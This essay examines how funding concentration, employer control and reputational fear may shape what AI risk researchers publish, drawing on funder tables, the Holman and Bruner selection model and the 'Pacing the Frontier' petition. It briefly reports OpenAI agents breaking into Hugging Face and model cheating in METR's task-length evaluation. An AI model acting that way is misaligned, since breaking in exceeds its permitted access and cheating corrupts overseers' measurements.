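The researchers Kempner surveyed wrote their own applications to a funder they badly needed. An academic who asks the NSF for money to study bias in chatbots is in almost the same position, so Kempner's survey is a good guide to what that academic will do. A researcher at OpenAI is in a different position because she has no grant for a senator to put on a list. But her company may want government contracts, light regulation and permission to release its next model. If it decides to avoid a subject that annoys the White House, a manager can give her other work, and she may never learn why. In that case, she would have no self-censorship to report in a survey. She would also risk her job if she responded defiantly, as 10% of Kempner's researchers did.

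The Canadian survey is a closer match, because it asked employees about an employer that controlled their contact with the press. It probably understates the problem at AI companies, which can block papers as well as interviews. The Canadian scientists in the best-known cases had already published their papers in *Nature* and *Science* when the press office stopped the interviews.

The firearm case applies only in part to AI risk research. Congress could severely limit firearm research by withholding funds because few others were paying for it, whereas AI companies spend vastly more on their own research than the American institute's $10 million. A hostile government can therefore cut grants to shrink the AI risk research done by universities and public institutes, which is the research least tied to the companies' interests, but it can't shrink the field as a whole this way.

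It is less clear which way "least drama" would push AI risk researchers. A company that sells AI has commercial reasons to play down danger, on top of the ordinary scientific ones. But Sacks assumes in his accusation that a company can also profit by playing danger up, and Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company. Climate scientists could check old forecasts against temperature and sea-level measurements, but few forecasts of harm from AI are old or precise enough to be checked against what happened.

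The misinformation researchers' experience may apply most closely to third-party evaluators. The Election Integrity Partnership got into trouble because it acted on its findings as well as publishing them, and did so while in contact with government officials. An evaluator whose tests help decide whether a company may release a model is doing something similar, and people who dislike the decision will ask who gave it that power. The evaluator will have to justify its role in the decision as well as the quality of its research.

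None of this shows that political hostility has already silenced AI risk researchers outside government. The steep growth in conference papers on AI safety since 2020 suggests there has been no general retreat. Researchers may still have shifted from fairness and misinformation towards security, as the British and American institutes have. A reasonable test would be to compare the topics of federally funded papers with those of company papers before and after March 2025, as long as someone read the papers and not just their titles.

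## Do funders shape what AI risk researchers say?

Most AI risk researchers outside companies and governments are funded by grants, and one funder gives far more than any other. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Its technical safety team alone granted more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

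| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly rich donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
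| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20M |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Taken at face value, they imply that Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the money in the digest in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. Part of the drop is due to the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth grows with OpenAI's.

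An organization's funders can be less independent of one another than they look. The safety research group FAR.AI received funding commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its main supporters. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

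Governments give much less than private funders, some of which also back government programmes. America's National Science Foundation partnered with Open Philanthropy on the $10.9 million of grants for safe AI it announced in 2023. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the supporters of Britain's £15 million alignment fund.

People with an unusual idea and no institution behind them have fewer places to apply. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants after 2017, averaging about $43,000. It is now closing, and its successor starts with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

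Coefficient admits that this concentration is a problem. In October 2025 it conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to correct its blind spots, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.)

### Anthropic's money

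Anthropic may be the largest new source of money. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion, based on the price in Anthropic's stock market launch a month later. If the founders gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, they would outspend Coefficient.

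Anthropic's founders may not give the money they have pledged. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will get the money or when. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the company goes public.

Employees' money should arrive sooner, because many of them can start selling or giving away most of their shares in spring 2027. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety and how much to causes such as malaria.

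Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion in late November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using those shares for lobbying or political donations, but the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. An economist who takes some of that money will be studying job losses with funding from a company that may cause them.

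A non-profit that depends on Anthropic shares for funding has an obvious conflict of interest when it judges whether Anthropic is safe. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which says outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. But according to Transformer, he has also noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic, and some in OpenAI. He added that he was not claiming the conflict "isn't affecting my views".

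The financial ties predate the pledge. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also took part. Most of the funders in the table are therefore backed by people or organisations that have invested in Anthropic, and it is mostly unclear how much they still hold.

Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, and concludes that the evaluator METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The figure is unconfirmed, and the conclusion would not follow from it. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. Crozier (2026) makes a milder charge in *Anthropic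 allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that groups warning about AI have backers allied with Anthropic. One of these groups, the Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism and publishes Transformer, refuses donations from leading AI companies and their employees.

Such policies prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest. But a rule about companies and their staff does not cover an early investor, whose wealth may depend on Anthropic more than a junior engineer's does. METR says it is much stricter in practice than its written rule requires.

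### How honest researchers can make a biased field

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) showed that a funder can bias a field without corrupting any researchers, though most arguments about funding are about whether money corrupts them. The funder only has to find researchers whose honest methods already favour it and pay them to do more research.

They took the idea from a medical disaster. In the 1970s cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, and many thought drugs that suppressed the irregular beats would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested whether patients lived longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle tested whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies paid for the quick studies. They also arranged for Morganroth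 to chair a conference on how regulators should judge the drugs.

Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after the companies hired him. Winkle changed his mind after he found signs of deadly side effects. He began testing more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989 a large trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo in people who had survived a heart attack. Over about ten months, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died, and 3.0% of those on the placebo. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

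A funder can change the balance of published findings without anyone lying or changing a method. Suppose ten laboratories each run one study of a chatbot that harms some users. Five use a method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and five use one that detects it 20% of the time. On average, four studies from the first group and one from the second report harm, which is half of the ten. The chatbot's maker then funds the second group, which triples its output to 15 studies, of which three report harm. Now only 7 of 20 studies report harm, or 35%, and a reader who counts papers will think the evidence of harm has weakened.

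A public agency can make this worse by rewarding good work. If it gives the second group more funding because that group publishes more, and the group's output doubles again, 10 of 35 studies (29%) will report harm.

Holman and Bruner's model extends this arithmetic by letting researchers learn from each other and students learn from researchers. Each of 20 simulated scientists chooses between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45%. Each scientist measures success slightly differently, so the rates they observe vary around the true ones, and the worse treatment looks better to some of them. In every round, they run trials of whichever treatment they believe is better, share the data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

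The company funds any scientist whose method makes the company's inferior treatment look at least three percentage points better than it is, which lets that scientist run more trials. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies an existing scientist's method with a probability equal to that scientist's share of all trials. The company's money therefore produces more favourable data and, over time, more scientists trained in the methods that generate it.

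The more the company paid, the less often the simulated scientists settled on the better treatment. Bribery cannot explain this, because funding in the model does not affect what a scientist believes about her own results. The effect also disappeared when all the scientists used the same method, because the company could no longer select scientists by their method.

In the model, as in the arithmetic, a public funder made matters worse by supporting the most productive scientists. The funder helped a lot if it ignored industry-funded trials when judging productivity. The model proves that this mechanism can work, but it can't show how large the effect is in any real field.

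Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that in technology research, scientists whom companies favour already get more data and better publications, then become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else. Readers often can't tell that a researcher has had company funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but a search of a large index of papers found only 472 by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since some recipients may have published nothing with the money and others several papers. Still, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found authors who disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests, which they attribute to the field's habits rather than deceit.

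A company can select researchers by controlling access to its data, just as a funder can by controlling money. For its joint studies of the 2020 election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and every experimental design needed its approval. The project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

### Tobacco, sugar and drugs

The best evidence that funding and findings go together comes from industries with a product to defend.

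In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference.

In 2013, Maira Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues found a similar pattern in reviews of whether sugar-sweetened drinks cause weight gain. In this small sample, ten of the 12 conclusions from authors without a conflict of interest supported a link, but only one of the six from authors with ties to the food industry did.

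The gap is much smaller for drugs and medical devices. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 comparisons of company-sponsored and other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did about as well as the others on the usual quality checks, which suggests that much of the bias came from choosing what to study and what to compare it with. Selective publication by companies may also explain some of the gap. Another possible explanation is innocent, as companies have good reason to spend money on drugs they expect to work.

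Funding probably matters more when researchers have more room for judgement. Drug trials have public registers and regulators who read the data, whereas researchers reviewing the evidence on passive smoking could weigh it more or less as they liked. AI risk researchers also have a lot of room for judgement. For example, METR's estimate of how long a task OpenAI's model Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

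### Can a philanthropist bias a field?

Coefficient has no drug to sell, but a funder's preferences can affect whom it selects even without a commercial interest. If its staff think AI might cause a catastrophe, they will tend to fund people who agree, and those people may prefer methods that are good at finding danger. If a worried donor, instead of the company, had tripled the output of the five sensitive laboratories in the chatbot example, 13 of 20 studies (65%) would have reported harm.

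That result is closer to the truth, because the harm in the example is real. If the chatbot were harmless and the sensitive method prone to false alarms, the donor's money would mislead people. Judging the effect of the money therefore requires knowing which method is better, as well as which side the donor favours, and people in AI risk research often disagree about the methods.

Critics disagree about how funders influence what researchers say. Bass thinks their money pays for exaggerated warnings. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Both could be partly right if donors favor researchers who say that AI is very dangerous and that careful companies should build it. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy,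 it answered similar complaints by saying that it turned down most proposals, for many different reasons, and that outsiders usually guessed the reason wrong.

Tallinn is another possible donor for Elmore's side. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among his priorities. But his fund expects to give about 3% as much as Coefficient in 2026.

A donor may also turn down work for reasons unrelated to its conclusions. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a podcast in which Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, said Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around late 2023. After that, Habryka said, Open Philanthropy could fund a project only if it was *obviously* low-risk for Moskovitz's reputation. Moskovitz has given a different reason for narrowing his giving,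 saying he had spread himself over too many causes and AI safety deserved more of his attention. Neither explanation involves suppressing a finding. But if Habryka is right, a researcher with an odd but important idea would be wise to make it look ordinary, much as Kempner's health researchers did with their grant applications.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge released "Democratising Risk", a paper criticising the study of existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They argued that a "techno-utopian" approach dominated the field and mixed its moral values into what looked like neutral analysis. They wanted more varied methods and more democratic decisions about risk. Much of the field's money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to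 do the most good per dollar. Many of the scholars they criticised belonged to that movement.

Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, described the response to drafts of a paper she wrote with Kemp. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many were helpful, but others accused Cremer and Kemp of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some tried to stop the paper, largely, she wrote, because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that people who criticised effective altruism's central figures could lose their funding. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors".

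Cremer put her name to this account, which makes it much better evidence than a rumour. But she did not name the senior scholars, and she wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were warranted. So her account is good evidence that people in the field were afraid of funders, but weak evidence that funders punished anyone. Fear alone is enough for a chilling effect, because a scholar can tell a junior colleague to drop a paper that no funder has read.

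Grantmakers replied under the post within days. One wrote that he would not count such criticism as "a black mark" in his decisions. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted it would be angry "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and that the authors had no reason to withhold the paper. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, offered to fund similar critiques.

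These public promises not to punish critics were useful because a funder who broke one would look bad. But they would reassure a critic less if her next application failed. Funders reject most applications and rarely explain why, so she could not tell whether she was being punished or had written a weak proposal.

One commenter thought that the hostile reviewers had a point, and that the paper covered too much, asserted things it should have argued for and ignored obvious replies. He agreed that a field is in serious trouble if critics lose money for criticising, but thought they should lose it if their criticism is poor. Another replied that it is hard to judge the quality of criticism separately from whether one agrees with it. Cremer complained of unequal standards, writing that reviewers had demanded a great deal of evidence for the value of democracy, while researchers in the field had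 adopted some of their favourite ideas with almost no peer-reviewed support.

Cremer went further in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), a Vox article that called existential risk "a field funded, populated, and driven by EAs". The same month, a group of effective altruists posted a long critique, *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, better known as "Doing EA Better". They stayed anonymous because, they said, open criticism could harm a person's career and chance of "ever getting funded again". When readers asked which works fear had kept from publication, the group replied that unpublished criticism is hard to point to, which is reasonable but did not answer the question.

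### Money for critics

Some funders have paid for criticism and dissent, which would be strange if they wanted agreement. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for criticism of effective altruism, which drew 341 entries and paid out about $120,000. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six essays on AI. Most of the winning essays argued that the danger was less likely, or further off, than many people in the field believed. One estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their trainers.

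Open Philanthropy also supported the Forecasting Research Institute, which reported on a forecasting tournament in 2023. People with strong records of predicting events gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among specialists. The institute published this result even though it was awkward for Open Philanthropy, whose AI programme exists largely because of such risks.

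Habryka's case is also evidence against retaliation by funders. He publicly complained that Moskovitz's worries about reputation had stifled Open Philanthropy. A year later he announced Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz was among its first donors.

Grants and results like these are better evidence than prizes. The six essay prizes together came to about 0.02% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Each prize paid for a single essay, but a researcher who wants to spend her career doubting her funder's main belief needs a salary for many years.

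Some safety organisations have attacked Anthropic just as its money was about to arrive. On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using safety as a brand while racing to build superintelligence. Signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Geoffrey Irving, a leading alignment researcher.

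Evidently not everyone is afraid of losing future grants, but the people who signed the statement may have had the least to lose. Months earlier, Transformer had named MIRI among the groups unlikely to get much of Anthropic's money. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Elon Musk's xAI, a rival of Anthropic, according to *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025). It would be more useful to know how many evaluators that hope to work with Anthropic considered signing and decided against it.

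Funders' simplest defence is that choosing projects is their job, which justifies choosing the questions they fund but not the answers. In the discussion under Cremer's post, one person asked whether an animal rights foundation may favour applicants who care about animals. It may, and Coefficient may likewise choose which subjects to fund. A malaria charity does no harm to science by funding only malaria research. But if it funds only teams whose trials find that its bed nets work, its evidence about bed nets becomes worthless, even if every trial is honest.

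In AI risk research, choosing a question to fund is hard to separate from taking a position on it. A funder that sets out to reduce the risk of an AI takeover has already decided that the risk is worth millions of dollars. Researchers who think a takeover is nearly impossible will rarely apply, and may look unsuitable if they do.

### Telling steering from agreement

A funder and a grantee may agree simply because they have read the same evidence. Suppose Coefficient funds a researcher to study whether chatbots deceive their users, and she reports that they do. Her critics could say she found what her funder wanted.

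Mara's views before the grant are the easiest thing to check. If she had published the same view years earlier, the money didn't change her mind. The funder could still have shaped what researchers say, since Morganroth would have passed the same test.

Grant renewals are better evidence of whether Coefficient steers its researchers. If it does, those whose results make AI look safer should lose their grants more often than equally careful colleagues whose results are alarming. Winkle's cancelled contracts are a single example of such a loss. To show a pattern, someone outside the funder would have to rate the quality of the studies without seeing their conclusions.

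A third method compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Many funders score proposals, and applicants just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it. If the winners' later conclusions move towards the funder's view and the rejected applicants' do not, the money is changing what people say. If the winners only publish more of what they already believed, the funder is selecting among existing views rather than changing them. The comparison works only if the rejected applicants find other funding, because otherwise many will leave the field and publish nothing.

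A funder could also test its own staff with matched proposals, as researchers once tested ethics boards. The test would cost very little and, if the applicants were invented, would harm nobody.

Outsiders can do almost none of this, because funders keep applicants' scores, the rejections and the reasons for them private. Coefficient could let an independent researcher study its files under a promise of confidentiality. Most applicants would presumably accept that if the results named no one.

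Holman and Bruner's remedy would be harder to apply. A public agency correcting for Coefficient's influence would have to compare applicants without counting the work Coefficient had paid for. So much of the field's research has depended on Coefficient's money that the agency might have little else by which to judge some of the best researchers.

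## Does fear for their reputation keep researchers quiet?

A researcher with a secure grant and a tolerant employer may still hold back because of what other people will think of her. Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to write that its next model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Some university computer scientists will dismiss the claim as science fiction, while some of her friends in AI safety will think 5% is complacent. A competitor, or a senator who dislikes her company, may quote the number without its caveats. She can avoid all of these reactions by leaving the estimate out.

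### Alarmist, complacent or quotable

The fear of sounding alarmist has weakened considerably. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment work as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of religious recruiters. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a training programme for newcomers to the field, rose about twentyfold in three years.

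Some of this fear is probably still justified. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that existential threats are not their main concern. A junior academic who talks about extinction may find that few colleagues in her department share her concern.

Fear of sounding complacent to safety colleagues is harder to document. The best testimony comes from a 2025 debate on LessWrong, the parent site of the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish. Two writers argued that people who work at AI companies and worry about extinction should say publicly that they would prefer a ban on superintelligence to the current race. They wanted the safety community to praise those who did and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who took such jobs and kept quiet.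 That norm would be uncomfortable for a researcher who is worried but thinks a ban is a bad idea. One commenter predicted that it would create pressure to make extreme statements.

But in the same debate, an OpenAI employee wrote that the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny. They opposed a ban or pause on AI in general, but not a pre-emptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. Evidently some people are willing to sound complacent in front of a worried audience. We also can't tell from one debate how much this fear has grown since 2023.

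There is better evidence that researchers increasingly fear being quoted. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began tightening control over what staff could publish and post online in about 2022, as they started selling products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because they saw little point in work they might not be able to release. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

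If a safety researcher admits to a weakness at her own company, a rival can also quote her to criticise it. The companies' chief executives already criticise each other. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called OpenAI's approach to a deal over military AI "safety theater", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised Anthropic in return.

Sympathetic politicians can also overstate what people have said. In July 2026, AI company employees signed a petition that asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Within a week, Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office cited the petition in a call for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Many signatories may want such rules, but the petition did not ask for them.

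### How a common view can look rare

The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. It includes pretending to agree as well as keeping quiet. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that each person who hides a view makes others more likely to hide it too, because people judge what is safe to say by what others are saying. Kuran used the idea to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, even though many people had privately disliked their governments for years.

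Suppose 20 safety researchers at a company all privately think it should slow down. They differ only in how much company they need before they will say so:

- Two will speak whatever happens.
- Six will speak once at least four colleagues have spoken.
- Twelve will speak once at least eight colleagues have spoken.

At first only two speak, so an outsider would guess that 10% of the team holds this view. Then two of the twelve most cautious people get job offers elsewhere and decide to speak early. That makes four speakers, which is enough for the six to speak too. Once ten people are speaking, the other ten join them. The two early speakers have led 16 others to speak without anyone changing their mind.

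Small differences can greatly change the outcome. If only one person had got a job offer, there would have been three speakers and nobody would have followed. If the company had recently dismissed a colleague, so that the six wanted to see five speakers before joining in, they would have stayed quiet despite the two early speakers.

However, a team in which only two people wanted to slow down would look the same at the start, so silence can't prove that people secretly agree. The theory is also easy to abuse, because a campaigner can explain away any lack of support by saying that everyone is afraid.

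In the 2025 debate, a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind described something close to Kuran's mechanism. This person had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, mostly at OpenAI, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete worth fearing. The fear persisted even when they were roughly indifferent about leaving the company. They came to think that few people were acting on their own beliefs about what was risky to say, and that almost everyone was watching everyone else.

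Google and OpenAI employees tried to overcome this problem in February 2026. In an open letter, they urged both companies not to let the US Department of War use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they accused the government of dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half were anonymous, although the organisers had checked that every signatory was a current employee. Colleagues can still see from anonymous signatures how many people agree, but not whom they could talk to.

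### The argument over speaking out

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the 2025 debate that even 12 respected people in one company would affect what their colleagues felt able to say, and that company leaders might eventually speak more openly too. He also thought politicians looked to the people building AI for a signal. Several elected officials had told him they noticed that AI companies warned of danger without asking anyone to stop them.

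Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that statements from a dozen people would make much difference. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had already given dramatic warnings, and many safety researchers disagreed with a ban. Nanda said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 company employees made such a statement. He also asked people not to assume that silence was a sign of corruption.

Nanda described limits on media work as normal for a large company. In his view, an employer lets staff talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if it trusts them not to say something that will become a hostile headline. An employee who broke that trust would probably lose permission for media work but keep her job. Nanda thought the limits had little effect on his influence, since only a small part of it comes from media work. He was more worried that senior managers would see safety researchers as troublemakers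 and stop listening to them. He recommended writing a persuasive memo for colleagues instead.

He conceded that anyone who thought he was fully speaking his mind on a recent podcast might have drawn some incorrect conclusions. He thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back.

That would solve the problem only if audiences knew what the speaker was leaving out. Listeners can discount a sales manager's enthusiasm fairly easily, because everyone knows which way a sales manager will exaggerate. A safety researcher's silence is much harder to correct for, because most people would expect a safety researcher to mention any danger. Soares argued that a company that lets its researchers discuss safety in public, but never call the race reckless, is using their work as reassurance. He thought a researcher in that position should consider resigning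 and giving this as the reason.

The two men were closer on internal advocacy. Soares agreed that for a little-known researcher, an honest attempt to change minds inside the company was probably even better than a public statement. An Anthropic employee reported regularly telling colleagues that AI development was reckless and facing little social backlash, but did not expect the same at other companies. Nanda may therefore be right about how to influence an employer. But the public can't see his influence inside DeepMind, only what he said on the podcast.

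### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that Gottheimer later cited. They warned that automated AI research might improve AI faster than people could understand or control it. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 people at OpenAI signed.

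The open letter is strong evidence that researchers are not generally keeping quiet. Far more people signed it at OpenAI alone than the 50 that Nanda had thought unlikely, although he had been talking about a much stronger statement. Nanda signed the letter and said he was glad to see a consensus across companies. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Soares thought the letter understated the danger. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

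The table gives the position on the day of publication. It combines a copy of the list of signatories in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) with LinkedIn staff numbers that Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Company | Signatories | Approximate share of staff | Share of signatories who were anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3% | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 2% | 35% |

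The share of staff who signed is roughest for Google, because the staff count covers only DeepMind and some signatories work elsewhere in the company. Most employees at all three companies did not sign. Some will have disagreed with the petition, and others may never have seen it or been too busy to think about it, so we can't tell from these figures how many were afraid to sign.

Anonymity is a slightly better sign of fear, since these people agreed with the text but did not want their names on it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition, but Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from Google, where the anonymous share was highest. In February, when employees made demands of their own leaders, about half the signatories were anonymous. This suggests that people sign more openly when their bosses approve. But the two documents were about different subjects, and some people may have stayed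 anonymous to avoid abuse from strangers.

#### Signing together and publishing alone

Signing something with a thousand other people is much safer than publishing alone. An organiser can collect names privately and release them together, so nobody has to go first. The petition's organisers probably did this, since it had 1,134 signatories on its first day and only a little over 1,300 a week later. To punish the employees who signed, OpenAI would have had to act against hundreds of people, including its chief scientist.

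Axios' *AI labs face prisoner’s dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. The signatories revealed no results and criticised no product. They asked the government to act on all companies together, so they were not asking their own employer to make a sacrifice that its rivals could avoid. By contrast, Mara's paper on bad medical advice has one author, concerns one company's product and contains a finding that a competitor could use in an advertisement. The petition is good evidence that staff can warn about AI in general, but weak evidence that they can publish an unflattering result about their employer.

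The 70 comments that signatories added are more informative because they wrote them in their own words. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" and so making a catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. The Decoder observed that the signatories disagreed with each other, and they seem to have felt free to say so.

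Two of the comments are close to Kuran's theory. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in America, China and the companies see that everyone else also wants to slow down. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. If OpenAI polled its staff privately, its managers would learn what employees thought, but employees would still not know that their colleagues agreed with them.

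A letter with many signatures can also exaggerate agreement. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to bring Altman back after the board dismissed him, so anyone who didn't sign was easy to notice. There was much less pressure of this kind in July 2026, when fewer than 4% of OpenAI's staff signed.

Signing the petition did not make everyone feel free to say more. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed it and still resigned in September so that he could speak. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had also signed, but they have not linked their dismissal to the petition. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made cautious employees wait for more colleagues to speak before doing so themselves. Nobody has repeated the petition since, so it can't show how willing OpenAI's staff are to speak now.

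### Writing for like-minded readers

AI safety researchers often publish their own work online, so they don't depend on journals, but they may have too few critics. According to Transformer, people in the field read each other's posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, live in the same few cities, and often share friends, houses and funders.

Researchers have good reasons to publish on forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also poor, because overworked reviewers have started using ChatGPT to do it. On the forums, an author can get a detailed, well-informed reply the same day, and anyone can read it for free.

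But those readers tend to share the author's assumptions. In 2023 Krueger wrote that safety researchers outside universities had given him several reasons for avoiding ordinary academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Joining the Alignment Forum requires earning the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, even for people who already work in alignment. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability, which examines how models work inside, keep rediscovering existing methods, a problem an outside reviewer would probably have caught.

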